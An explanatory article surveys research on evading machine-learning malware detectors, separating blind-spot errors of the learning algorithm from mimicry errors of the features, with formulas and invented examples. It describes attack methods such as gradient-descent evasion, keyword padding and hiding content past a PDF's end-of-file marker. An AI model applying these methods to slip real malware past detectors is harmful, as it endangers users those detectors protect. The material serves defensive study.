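# Whether classifier vulnerability to evasion comes from the learning algorithm or from the feature representation

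## What can go wrong when a classifier is evaded?

A classifier is a program that learns to sort objects into classes from examples whose classes are already known. Security software uses classifiers to separate malicious files, emails and network traffic from legitimate ones, because malware varies too much for lists of known signatures to keep up. Security differs from most uses of machine learning because an attacker is trying to make the classifier fail, and can keep altering a malicious file until it gets through. Evasion means changing a malicious sample after training so that the classifier labels it legitimate. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, lists malware detectors, PDF scanners, Android app scanners and network intrusion detectors among the systems that researchers have evaded.

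An evasion can succeed for two reasons. The altered object may land in a region that the training examples never covered, where the classifier's label is more or less accidental. This is a fault of the learning algorithm, the procedure that chose the classifier from the training data. The altered object may instead match legitimate ones in everything the classifier measures, which is a fault of the feature representation, the mapping that turns an object into numbers.

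### From a PDF file to a label

Much of the research used a detector of malicious PDF files as its example. A PDF file is a collection of objects, most of which carry keywords that determine how the reading software handles them. For example, /JavaScript introduces a script, /OpenAction triggers an automatic action, and /EmbeddedFile marks a file packed inside the document. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2022), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, treats such keywords as only a first hint of malice, since many harmless documents contain them too. A detector therefore has to weigh many keywords together.

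A parser reads the file and picks out the keywords. Feature extraction then counts how often each one occurs and writes the counts into a list of numbers, the feature vector x, with one entry (a feature) per keyword. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) used about 100 keywords and capped every count at 100. During training, the learning algorithm receives the vectors of files with known labels, −1 for legitimate and +1 for malicious, and chooses a decision function g(x), which turns any vector into a single score. The detector labels a new file legitimate if its score is below a threshold, normally zero, and malicious otherwise.

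After the counting step, the classifier uses only the counts, so two files with the same counts get the same score and label, whatever else they contain.

Two error rates describe how well a detector works. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate files that it labels malicious, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious files that it labels legitimate. Moving the detection threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. Because users soon lose patience with false alarms, researchers usually fix the false positive rate at a low value, such as the 0.5% used by Biggio and colleagues, and then measure how much malware the detector misses. Several PDF detectors in the survey caught more than 99% of malicious files while raising fewer than one false alarm per thousand legitimate ones, but nobody had altered those files to fool the detectors. These results are little guide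 to performance under evasion, because the test files came from the same sort of source as the training files.

### Where the attacker can act

In an evasion attack, the attacker controls only the file, not the steps that turn it into counts and then a score. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack, called poisoning. To lower the score, the attacker has to change the file in a way that changes the counts. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, gives an example of a change that fails. Padding a program with code that never runs has no effect on a detector that only watches what the program does when it runs.

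One way to evade a detector is to exploit its parser. Some parsers read material placed after the end-of-file marker, but Adobe Reader ignores that material, so an attacker can put keywords there that affect only the detector. Patching the parser to ignore the material too fixes the problem. Since parsing is part of the mapping from file to numbers, the patch is a repair to the feature representation, though an easy one.

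Adding ordinary content is harder to stop. The PDF format lets software update a document by appending a new body, a new table of objects and a new trailer to the old ones, so inserting keywords is easy. Deleting an object, on the other hand, tends to corrupt the file or break the attack that it carries. Researchers express this as an addition-only constraint, under which the attacker can raise feature values but not lower them. They also set an attack budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. If x⁰ is the vector of the original file and x that of the altered one, the two limits for the PDF detector are

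x ≥ x⁰ in every entry, and Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d_max is simply the number of keywords that the attacker may add. Within these limits the attacker looks for the vector with the lowest score. A file that only just crosses the threshold would do for a day, but the defender could catch it again by shifting the threshold slightly, which is why Biggio and colleagues assume an attacker who pushes g(x) as low as the budget allows.

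How well an attacker can evade a classifier depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with full knowledge has the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained decision function. NIST calls this a white-box attack. It is rare in practice, but it gives the defender a worst case to plan for. An attacker with limited knowledge has the features and the type of learning algorithm, but neither the training data nor the trained function. This attacker trains a substitute classifier on similar files and attacks that instead. NIST counts such cases as gray-box attacks, and notes that knowing the features matters particularly in fields like cybersecurity, where features are extracted in a separate step before training. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit files and observe the classifier's output. Biggio and Roli point out that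 even this attacker must have some idea of what kind of features the classifier uses, or no alteration would have any effect.

The obvious defense is adversarial training, in which the defender generates attack samples against the classifier, adds them to the training data labeled as malicious, and retrains, usually over several rounds. Biggio and Roli trace the idea to 2004 work on spam filters. Whether it helps depends on which of the two faults the attack exploited.

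### Two altered files

Suppose a detector counts only two keywords, /JavaScript and /PageLayout, and call the counts a and b. The numbers here are invented. Legitimate training files have few scripts and some page formatting, with a equal to 0 or 1 and b between 3 and 8. Malicious training files have a between 1 and 3 and b equal to 0 or 1. The learning algorithm produces g(x) = a − b + 1, which labels every training file correctly. Two malicious files then arrive, and their senders can only add keywords.

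| File | a (/JavaScript) | b (/PageLayout) | g(x) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary document | 1 | 5 | −3 | legitimate |
| File A, original | 3 | 0 | 4 | malicious |
| File A, 60 keywords added | 3 | 60 | −56 | legitimate |
| File B, original | 1 | 0 | 2 | malicious |
| File B, 5 keywords added | 1 | 5 | −3 | legitimate |

The altered file A resembles nothing in the training data. No training file of either class has more than eight /PageLayout keywords, and no legitimate one has three scripts. The detector accepts A, with far more confidence than it accepts an ordinary document, only because its boundary is a straight line that extends beyond the training data and happens to leave the whole upper part of the plane on the legitimate side. A blind spot is a region with almost no training data of either class, and a blind-spot evasion is one that ends in a blind spot the detector labels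 legitimate.

File B has the same counts as the ordinary document. This is mimicry evasion, in which the altered sample's feature values are indistinguishable from those of legitimate samples. If ten legitimate and ten malicious files all have a = 1 and b = 5, any decision function gives all twenty the same label and misclassifies ten of them.

Adversarial training distinguishes the two cases. If the altered file A is added to the training data as malicious, the learning algorithm can switch to a function such as g(x) = 30a − b − 28, which catches file A and still labels every original training file correctly. But three more /PageLayout keywords take file A's score below zero again, because the new line leaves its own open region. A better choice is a function with enclosure, meaning that it labels as legitimate only a bounded region around the legitimate training data, such as the rectangle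 where a is at most 1 and b lies between 3 and 8. File A can never enter this rectangle, because its three scripts cannot be removed. If the altered file B is added as malicious instead, the learning algorithm must either keep accepting file B or start rejecting ordinary documents.

The diagnosis also depends on how much the attacker can do. With a budget of two added keywords, neither file evades detection. With three, file B has the same counts as a legitimate document, while file A needs five before the original detector accepts it. If the sender of file A could delete scripts as well as add formatting, they could make it match an ordinary document too. So when researchers call a set of features vulnerable, they mean vulnerable to an attacker with a stated budget and constraints.

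### Why the defender needs to know which it was

Either file counts as one false negative, so the two look the same in the usual measurements, but their repairs have little in common. Blind-spot evasion calls for a different decision function on the same features: enclosure, a rule that rejects samples far from all training data, or retraining on attack samples. The drawback is mostly more false positives. With the rectangle above, a benign document with twelve /PageLayout keywords is flagged as malicious. Biggio and colleagues expected from the start that tighter enclosure would have to be balanced against such errors.

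Defending against mimicry evasion requires new features. For example, a defender might run the scripts inside a PDF and record what they do, instead of counting them. Maiorca and colleagues note in their survey that executing a file's contents takes considerably more time and computing power than reading its structure.

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) studied the iCub, a humanoid robot that recognises objects in two stages. A large pretrained neural network turns the camera image into a feature vector, and a small classifier then names the object. The robot can retrain the classifier as it operates, but its hardware is too limited to retrain the network. Melis and colleagues concluded that changing the classifier is enough to detect blind-spot samples, but that an altered image whose features match those of another kind of object would require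 at least retraining the network.

A wrong diagnosis wastes effort. Retraining against mimicry will bring little improvement, or will bring it only by rejecting more legitimate files. If the problem is blind spots, a team that rebuilds its features may spend months on something a tighter boundary would have fixed, and the new features will also have blind spots if the learning algorithm stays the same. In a real detector with a hundred features, the two faults will often occur together, so the team has to work out how much of the damage each one causes.

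### How the distinction took shape

The distinction developed over about four years, almost entirely in work by one laboratory at the University of Cagliari and its collaborators. It began in the conclusion of the 2013 paper on PDF evasion, where Biggio and colleagues observed that the more tightly a decision function encloses the legitimate samples, the more the attacker has to imitate them. They added that this may not always be possible, because a malicious PDF still has to contain a working exploit. They suggested training classifiers with a penalty for labelling blind spots legitimate.

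In the same paper, Biggio and colleagues also questioned whether the logical structure of a PDF is enough to reveal malware at all. Their reason was that the keywords the attack added most often, including /Linearized, /OpenAction, /Comment and /PageLayout, occur mainly in legitimate files, and anyone can insert them. The paper therefore contains both sides of the later distinction between the learning algorithm and the features, but does not connect them. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) turned the remark on enclosure into a guideline for designers and added that imitation may also fail because some features may be immutable.

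*One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) explained why blind spots exist. A learning algorithm minimises the error it expects on data like the training data. A region where such data almost never occur contributes almost nothing to that error, so the algorithm can give it either label. The attacker then moves malicious samples into those regions. The paper compared the trained classifier's error on the altered samples with that of the best classifier for those samples. The difference is the error that a better decision function could remove. The paper did not separately address the errors that even the best classifier would make. It again proposed enclosure as the remedy, and the recommendations in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) also included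 enclosure.

In 2017, Melis and colleagues, in their study of the iCub robot, attributed blind-spot samples to the classification algorithm and indistinguishable ones to the feature representation. Later that year, *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) introduced the field's current names for these faults, learning vulnerability and feature vulnerability. Of the error an attack causes, learning vulnerability is the part that a better decision function on the same features would remove, and feature vulnerability is the part that no such function can remove. The paper also gives a formula for the sum of the two and proposes a way to estimate feature vulnerability.

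A failed defence led them to it. They had built a detector for Flash files, a format for animations and games on web pages, but retraining it on the attacks that evaded it made it little more robust. Their explanation was that the attack samples had moved towards the legitimate files in feature space, and that none of the features they used was both much more common in malware than in legitimate files and impossible to remove.

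## How are the extra errors divided between algorithm and features?

Retraining had done little for the Flash detector, and Maiorca and colleagues wanted to measure how much of the damage no retraining could repair. This requires a benchmark that does not depend on the learning algorithm, such as the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier can reach on a given distribution of feature vectors and labels.

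### The best that any classifier can do

Suppose that files arrive at random from a fixed distribution p(x, y) of feature vectors x and true labels y. Let f(x) be the label that a decision function assigns. The zero-one loss ℓ(y, f(x)) equals 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected error is the average loss over everything that might arrive,

E(f) = average of ℓ(y, f(x)) over (x, y) drawn from p,

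or simply the share of files that f mislabels.

Now take a single feature vector x. If f labels it legitimate, the errors there are the malicious files with those features, a share p(x, +1) of all files. If f labels it malicious, the errors are the legitimate files with those features, a share p(x, −1). The choice at one vector has no effect on the errors at another, so the lowest possible error comes from taking the cheaper label everywhere:

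E(f*) = Σₓ min{ p(x, −1), p(x, +1) }.

Here f* is a Bayes classifier, which makes the choice with the lower expected loss at every vector, and E(f*) is the Bayes error. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. If 3% of all files are legitimate documents with one script and five formatting keywords, and another 1% are malware with the same counts, the Bayes classifier accepts them all and misclassifies the 1%, an error that more training data would not remove.

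In a blind spot both shares are zero or nearly zero, so minimising the expected error does not determine the label. If one file in ten thousand falls in some region, mislabelling the whole region adds at most 0.0001 to the error. Biggio and Roli trace this insensitivity to the stationarity assumption that the files to be classified come from the same distribution as the training files, an assumption that an attacker breaks.

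Mathematical work on when the best classifier is unique also ignores blind spots. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) defines the Bayes classifier as unique if the vectors where both labels are equally good have a total probability of zero. Empty regions also have probability zero, so two classifiers can disagree throughout them and still count as the same. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples (inputs altered so that it mislabels them) if the data fill the whole domain, but it can have them if the data leave gaps. This result covers only blind spots because it assumes that every point has one true label, which rules out a malicious file with exactly the same features as a legitimate one.

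### What the attack changes

To bring in the attacker, Maiorca and colleagues use a function a, where a(x) is the feature vector that the attacker submits in place of x. The error under attack is

E_a(f) = average of ℓ(y, f(a(x))) over (x, y) drawn from p.

The function comes from the 2015 paper on one-and-a-half-class classifiers, in which Biggio and colleagues apply it only to malicious samples. Maiorca and colleagues do not repeat this condition, but it should also apply to their formula, since people who send ordinary documents have no reason to disguise them.

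Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, describes the attack by its effect on the whole population of malware:

p_ts(x′ | y = +1) = ∫ p(x′ | x, y = +1) p_tr(x | y = +1) dx.

On the right, p_tr is the distribution of malware in training, and p(x′ | x, y = +1) is the probability that the attacker turns a malicious sample at x into one at x′. Summing the product of the two over all x gives p_ts, the distribution of malware at test time. The distribution of legitimate samples does not change.

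After the attack, the defender faces another ordinary classification problem, with the same legitimate files but a new population of malware. The Bayes classifier for this problem, f′, has the lowest error, E_a(f′), that any decision function can reach on the altered data with the same features.

### The formula

In 2015, Biggio and colleagues defined two differences, given here in the later notation. The first, E_a(f*) − E(f*), is the error that the attack adds, all of it malware that newly escapes. The second, E_a(f*) − E_a(f′), is the part that a better decision function could remove. Subtracting the second from the first leaves E_a(f′) − E(f*), which the 2015 paper does not name but which can be seen in its one-dimensional example. A cut at zero separates the classes perfectly until the malware shifts towards the legitimate samples. The best new cut then misses much less malware than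 the old one, but it still misses some and also flags a few legitimate samples.

Maiorca and colleagues added the remainder to the formula and named both parts:

E_a(f*) − E(f*) = [E_a(f′) − E(f*)] + [E_a(f*) − E_a(f′)].

The first bracket is the feature vulnerability and the second is the learning vulnerability. The equation would hold for any f′, since E_a(f′) cancels. The split is meaningful because f′ is chosen as the best classifier for the altered data.

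The feature vulnerability is the Bayes error after the attack minus the Bayes error before it. Each Bayes error is the minimum over every possible decision function, so a better learning algorithm cannot lower either one. If the Bayes error has risen, the attack has made the two classes overlap more in feature space, and only features that tell them apart again will lower it.

The two terms in the learning vulnerability use the same data and features and differ only in the decision function. Replacing f* with f′ would eliminate this error, which is the defender's aim in retraining on the attack samples.

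A division from outside Cagliari helps to place these terms. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, list three openings for an attacker who wants to get a Windows program past a detector:

- concept drift, where malware no longer follows the distribution that the detector learned
- modelling error, where the detector underestimates the probability that a file is malicious
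- the Bayes error itself, which exists wherever the classes overlap.

They also recommend better features to reduce the Bayes error, but do not expect it to reach zero in practice. Their Bayes error category is broader than feature vulnerability because it includes overlap that existed before any attack. They have no separate category for blind spots. An attack sample in an empty region counts as drift if p is the training distribution, and as modelling error if p already includes the attacks.

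### Three cells

A small example with invented numbers shows how the formula works and where it runs into difficulty. Legitimate and malicious files are equally common, and feature space is divided into three cells. All legitimate files fall in cell L, all malware falls in cell M, and cell V contains no files. The learned classifier labels L and V legitimate and M malicious. It makes no errors, so it is a Bayes classifier and E(f*) = 0. Each cell contains many different feature vectors, so one function, a, can send files from M to different places.

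The attacker moves 60% of the malware to V and 20% to L, and leaves the rest in place. The table gives each group as a share of all files. Its last column is for a second attack, which comes later.

| Cell | Legitimate files | Malware before the attack | Malware after the first attack | Malware after the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
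| M | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After the first attack, f* accepts the malware in V and in L, so its error rises from 0 to 0.40. Relabelling V as malicious removes 0.30 of this error and adds none, because V contains no legitimate files. Relabelling L would remove the other 0.10 but reject all the legitimate files, which are half of the total. The best classifier f′ therefore relabels only V, and E_a(f′) = 0.10. The feature vulnerability is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10, which is the malware among the legitimate files, and the learning vulnerability is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, which is the malware in the blind spot.

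But the label of V was arbitrary, because a classifier that rejected V would also have made no errors before the attack and so would also have been a Bayes classifier. Its error under the same attack is 0.10, all due to the features, so its learning vulnerability is zero. The feature vulnerability is the same for both classifiers, because it compares two minimum errors and does not depend on which classifier reaches them. The learning vulnerability can be anything from 0 to 0.30, depending on how much of V the chosen f* accepts, so a figure for it means little unless the classifier is specified.

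The match between blind spots and learning vulnerability also depends on how common malware is. Suppose that two thirds of all files are malicious and the attacker moves all of them into L. The attack is then entirely mimicry, and no file is in a blind spot. The old classifier accepts every file, so its error is 2/3. The best classifier for the altered data rejects L, because malware there outnumbers legitimate files two to one, and its error is 1/3. By the formula, half of the damage is learning vulnerability, but removing it requires rejecting every legitimate file.

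Few defenders would call that a repair. The result comes from the zero-one loss, which counts a false alarm and missed malware as equally bad. Anderson and colleagues point out that malware detectors often run with a conservative threshold, because benign files are so numerous that even a low false positive rate can produce an overwhelming number of alarms. The formula still holds if E weights the two kinds of error differently, as long as f* and f′ both minimise the same weighted error. If a false alarm counts three times as much as a miss, rejecting L gives a weighted error of 3 × 1/3 = 1 and accepting it gives 2/3. So f′ accepts L, and all the damage counts as feature vulnerability because the defender's priorities changed, even though the files and the attack did not.

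### When the attacker moves again

The division holds for one fixed attack, and a defender who acts on it may provoke a different one. In the table's example, three quarters of the damage was learning vulnerability, so the defender relabels V and expects the error to fall from 0.40 to 0.10. The attacker notices that files in V no longer get through and moves 40% of all malware from V to L. Now L contains 60% of the malware, V and M contain 20% each, and the error is 0.30. Relabelling L would raise the error to 0.50, and V and M already have the right label, so no further relabelling helps.

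The second attack would have done the same damage to the original classifier as the first, with 0.30 escaping through L and 0.10 through V. But its feature vulnerability is 0.30 and its learning vulnerability is 0.10, the reverse of the first attack. The defender's actual improvement, from 0.40 to 0.30, equals the learning vulnerability under the second attack. If both moves were within the attack budget from the start, the first division was accurate for the attack that had happened but a poor forecast of what relabelling V would achieve.

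An attacker might well still choose V first, because V may take fewer changes to reach or because the classifier may give it a lower score than L, as the detector with two keywords did with file A. Early attacks against a detector can therefore make its features look better than they are. This would not be a problem if imitating legitimate files were beyond the attacker's budget, because the malware in V would then have no other way to evade detection.

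The function a(x) depends on the file and not on the classifier, so the formula measures the error of f′ on attacks that may have been made to fool f*. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016), the altered vector is O(β, x), where β stands for the parameters of the classifier under attack. Each retraining changes β and so may change the attack. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines the adversarial Bayes-optimal error as the lowest error that any classifier can achieve against an attacker who responds to it, which is a different quantity from E_a(f′). The classifier that achieves this error may also differ considerably from the Bayes classifier, according to *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019).

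### A negative vulnerability

The learning vulnerability cannot be negative, since f′ is by definition at least as good on the altered data as any other classifier, including f*. The feature vulnerability can be negative, because an attack may make the classes easier to separate.

For example, if 20% of the malware instead starts in L, f* has to accept that malware, which is 0.10 of all files, so E(f*) = 0.10. The attacker then moves all the malware, including the files already in L, to V. Now f* misses all of it, so E_a(f*) = 0.50. A classifier f′ that rejects V makes no errors, so E_a(f′) = 0. The feature vulnerability is 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 and the learning vulnerability is 0.50, which add up to the actual rise of 0.40.

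An attack that pushes the score as low as the budget allows will move even files that were already getting through, whenever V scores lower than L. This can also happen in practice, since Maiorca and colleagues found in the 2020 journal version of their Flash paper that the overlap between the classes shrank under attack.

When a term is negative, the terms can't be read as shares of the damage. In the example, the learning vulnerability is 125% of the rise in error. A negative feature term also doesn't mean that the features are safe. This attack did not exploit their weakness, but an attacker with the same budget might have moved the files in M to L instead.

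### What a real learner adds

Both f* and f′ are ideal classifiers, and computing either would require knowing the distribution exactly. A real learning algorithm has a finite training set and searches a limited class of functions, such as straight lines or decision trees of a certain depth. Call the classifier that it produces f̂. The rise in its error under attack is

E_a(f̂) − E(f̂) = [E_a(f′) − E(f*)] + [E_a(f̂) − E_a(f′)] − [E(f̂) − E(f*)].

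The feature vulnerability is unchanged. The middle bracket is the gap in error between the trained classifier f̂ and the best classifier for the altered data, and the last bracket subtracts the excess error that f̂ already had before the attack. The formula of Maiorca and colleagues is the special case in which f̂ is a Bayes classifier, so the last bracket is zero.

Theorists study learners that come close to this ideal. *Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021) uses an (ε, δ)-Bayes optimal learning algorithm, roughly one whose error exceeds the Bayes error by at most ε, except with a small probability δ. The last bracket is small for such a learner, but the middle bracket can still be large, because having near-Bayes error on ordinary files does not limit how the learner classifies files in an empty region.

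The middle bracket also mixes causes that need different fixes. Suppose that the three cells lie along a single feature, the number of formatting keywords, with M at low counts, L in the middle and V at very high counts, and that the learner can only use rules of the form "legitimate if the count is above t". Any such rule that accepts L also accepts V. After the first attack, the best threshold is still the one between M and L, with an error of 0.40, so retraining changes nothing. The feature vulnerability is still only 0.10. The other 0.30 would disappear if the learner could also set an upper limit on the count.

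In 2015 Biggio and colleagues had defined the best classifier after the attack as the best within a class of functions 𝓕, whereas Maiorca and colleagues used the best of all classifiers. In this example, if 𝓕 contains only single thresholds, the old classifier does as well as the best one in 𝓕, so the whole 0.40 seems to come from the features. But if the standard is the Bayes classifier, 0.30 of it comes from the learner.

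Too little data can have a similar effect. V may contain an enormous number of feature vectors, and a learner trained on a few hundred attack samples from one small region may learn to reject only that region. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) lists, among the possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable, that robust learning needs too much training data, or that the data suffice but the computation is intractable. The paper offers evidence against the first explanation. Under a standard assumption about the data, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples contain enough information to identify it, though a practical algorithm may still fail to find it.

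Failed retraining is therefore weak evidence that the features are vulnerable. The cause may instead be a learner limited to a narrow class of functions, too few attack samples, or an attacker who has moved to another part of the region the classifier misclassifies. Before designing new features, a defender can try a more flexible learner and more varied attack samples with the existing features. If the error under a fixed attack falls without a matching rise in false alarms, at least that much of the error came from something other than the features.

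## How do attacks reach empty regions, and how do they reach legitimate samples?

The attacker's search method partly determines whether an altered file ends up in an empty region or among legitimate files. Many later papers build on the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, in which one setting, λ, controls how strongly the search pulls the altered file toward legitimate ones. Earlier attacks worked only on linear classifiers and on those that confine one class to a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. The 2013 attack works on any classifier whose decision function is smooth enough to have a slope almost everywhere.

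### Following the slope downhill

The goal, as before, is the lowest score that the budget allows:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here d is a distance, which for PDF keywords is the number of keywords added. An attacker with limited knowledge minimises the substitute classifier's score instead.

With a hundred features there are far too many vectors to try them all. The attack therefore follows the gradient of g, a list with one slope per feature that gives how fast the score rises as that feature increases. Moving against the gradient lowers the score fastest. The algorithm repeats four steps:

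1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length one.
2. Move a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point exceeds the budget or breaks another constraint, project it, which means moving it back to the edge of the allowed region.
4. Stop once a step brings almost no improvement.

The projection lets the search continue after it reaches the limit on changes. The search then stays at the limit, replacing changes that helped little with ones that help more. Under the addition-only constraint, it can remove keywords it added, but it cannot reduce any keyword's count below its count in the original file.

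Keyword counts are whole numbers, so a step along the exact gradient would produce fractions. The attack instead changes one count at a time, choosing the keyword with the steepest slope among the changes the constraints allow. A whole keyword can be a large step, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* warns that such a step may overshoot a minimum and raise the score. The attack therefore skips any change that would raise it.

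### Why the descent ends in empty regions

For many classifiers, the score in effect estimates how probable each label is given the features, but not how common files with those features are. A vector that no real file has ever had can therefore score lower than an ordinary document, and nothing in the objective discourages the attacker from choosing it. Training also does little to constrain the scores of such vectors.

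Melis and colleagues point out that when there are many features, or when a wide gap separates the classes, a classifier may assign labels, sometimes with high confidence, to very large regions that contain hardly any data. A search that only moves away from malware will usually enter one of these regions.

The file then evades detection only if the classifier labels that region legitimate. Biggio and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers in a two-dimensional feature space. The first draws a closed boundary around the malware and labels everything outside it legitimate, so any path that leads far enough from the malware produces a blind-spot evasion. The second draws its closed boundary around the legitimate files. The same attack may fail against it by stalling on a plateau outside the boundary, where the score is still positive and the slope is too small to guide it lower.

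### Adding a pull towards legitimate files

To keep the search out of empty regions, Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), with k((x − xᵢ)/h) = exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n files xᵢ that the attacker has collected and the classifier labels legitimate. Each file contributes a small hill centred on its feature vector, with a width set by the bandwidth h. The hills add up where legitimate files are crowded together, so the sum estimates how common legitimate files are near x. This is called a kernel density estimate. Minimising F therefore means looking for both a low score and a high density of legitimate files.

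The weight λ sets how much the density influences the attack. At λ = 0, the attack is plain descent on g. Biggio and colleagues call the extra term the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious packets as normal traffic to evade network monitors. Its slope is proportional to λ/(nh), so the term will hardly affect the search unless λ is large enough to make λ/(nh) comparable with the range of g.

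The earlier two-keyword detector, g(x) = a − b + 1, shows the effect. Suppose the attacker may add 20 keywords and has collected one legitimate document, with a = 1 and b = 5. Let h = 2 and compare λ = 0 with λ = 100. These numbers are also invented.

| File | λ | a (/JavaScript) | b (/PageLayout) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File A, original | – | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| File A, attacked | 0 | 3 | 20 | −16 |
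| File A, attacked | 100 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| File B, original | – | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| File B, attacked | 0 | 1 | 20 | −18 |
| File B, attacked | 100 | 1 | 5 | −3 |

At λ = 0, every added /PageLayout keyword lowers the score g by one, so the search uses its whole budget and moves both files far beyond the training data. At λ = 100, the search stops after five keywords. For file A, a sixth would also lower g by one, but it would raise the objective F from about −38 to about −24 because it would move the file away from the legitimate document.

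File B now has exactly the same counts as that document, so it evades by mimicry. File A still has its three scripts, so it evades through a blind spot, though one closer to the legitimate files. A positive λ produces mimicry only if the constraints let the file reach the region of legitimate files.

With this pull, both files end with a much less favourable score for the attacker than at λ = 0, and in general the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score. The 2014 chapter on support vector machines adds that the density term can make the search miss blind spots where evasion would have succeeded, which matters most when the attacker's budget is small.

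In return, an attack that ends among legitimate files should be more dependable for an attacker who has only a substitute classifier. The substitute and the real detector may label a sample differently in a region without data, but both are likely to accept one among legitimate files because both were trained on examples there.

### A 3 that turns into a 7

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on handwritten digits, where the result is visible. They trained a linear support vector machine to tell 3s from 7s, using 100 images of 28 × 28 pixels. This type of classifier places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training samples. The 3s stood in for malware and the 7s for legitimate files.

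Each pixel has a grey level from 0 to 255. The attack could change the levels in one image by a total of 5,000, in steps of 10. That total is about equal to turning 20 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white. The attack could make pixels darker or lighter, so it had no addition-only constraint.

At λ = 0 the score fell quickly, and the classifier soon accepted the image as a 7 because the attack had made it unlike a 3. Even after 500 steps, the image only weakly resembled a 7. At λ = 10 the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. This single image was chosen to illustrate the two kinds of path, so it does not show how often either occurs.

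### The test on PDF files

The larger experiment used PDF files, which Maiorca and colleagues describe in their survey as the most dangerous carrier of malware from 2010 to 2014. Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from the Contagio collection and 500 benign files from the web. They averaged the results over five random splits of these files, each with 500 for training and 500 for testing.

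The attacker could add up to 50 keywords. For each limit on added keywords, the researchers measured the false negative rate at a false positive rate of 0.5%. They ran the attack both with full knowledge of the detector and with a substitute trained on only 100 files that the detector had labelled.

They attacked the linear support vector machine, another with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, and a small neural network with one hidden layer. The RBF version scores a file by its similarity to stored training samples and can draw curved boundaries. For the density term, they used h = 10 and at most the 50 nearest legitimate files, so they set λ = 50 × 10 = 500.

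| Classifier | λ = 0 | λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | almost always evaded after 5 to 10 added keywords | evaded less often for the same budget |
| RBF support vector machine | harder to evade than the linear one | evaded much more often by an attacker with full knowledge |
| Neural network | apparently much more robust than either | evaded far more often, with full or limited knowledge |

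The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the attack on the linear classifier kept adding the same keyword until it reached the cap of 100. This was usually /Linearized, which marks a document arranged for fast viewing on the web. A document has to declare this only once, so a file with ten such keywords probably doesn't look like any legitimate file. The density term weakened the attack on this classifier, which also suggests that the quickest way to evade it did not lead towards legitimate files.

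At λ = 0, attacks prepared on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. The 2014 chapter reports that, against the RBF classifier, the density term brought no significant gain when the attacker had only a substitute, although it was expected to make attacks more dependable.

These rates don't show which fault let a file evade the classifier. The success at λ = 500 shows that the density term helped the search find evading files, but those files may still have differed from every legitimate one. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker who can only add keywords may find it hard to imitate legitimate files properly.

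### Flat gradients mistaken for security

With only the λ = 0 results, a defender would have chosen the neural network. Its apparent strength came from the shape of its output. The network adds up the signals of its hidden neurons into a number s(x) and squeezes this into a score between 0 and 1:

g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))), so that ∂g/∂xᵢ = g(x)(1 − g(x)) ∂s/∂xᵢ.

When the network is almost certain that a file is malicious, g is close to 1 and the factor 1 − g is close to zero. Lowering s from 10 to 9 changes the score by only 0.00008, whereas lowering it from 1 to 0 changes it by 0.23. The hidden neurons squeeze their inputs in the same way, which can flatten the slope further, and for many malicious files the descent could not start.

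The density term still has a slope on the plateau, so it could move these files off it and towards the legitimate ones, where the score eventually fell. The low miss rate at λ = 0 had reflected a weakness of the search. An attacker could also remove part of the problem by minimising s instead of g, since s ranks files in the same order but does not flatten out.

Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who helped develop the 2013 attack, had earlier run into a similar problem. Biggio and Roli recount that the two built a PDF detector with an RBF support vector machine, and that their most aggressive attack on it succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the classifier's complicated nonlinear transformation made it robust. Biggio and Roli reject this explanation because the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. Šrndić and Laskov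 later used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied how this happens with RBF classifiers, whose decision function is

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + c.

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the training samples and their labels, αᵢ are learned weights and c is a learned constant. The parameter γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If γ is large, each exponential is close to zero except very near its training sample, so the score is almost constant between samples. A descent that starts near one class can get stuck in this flat region before it reaches the other class, or move away from the boundary.

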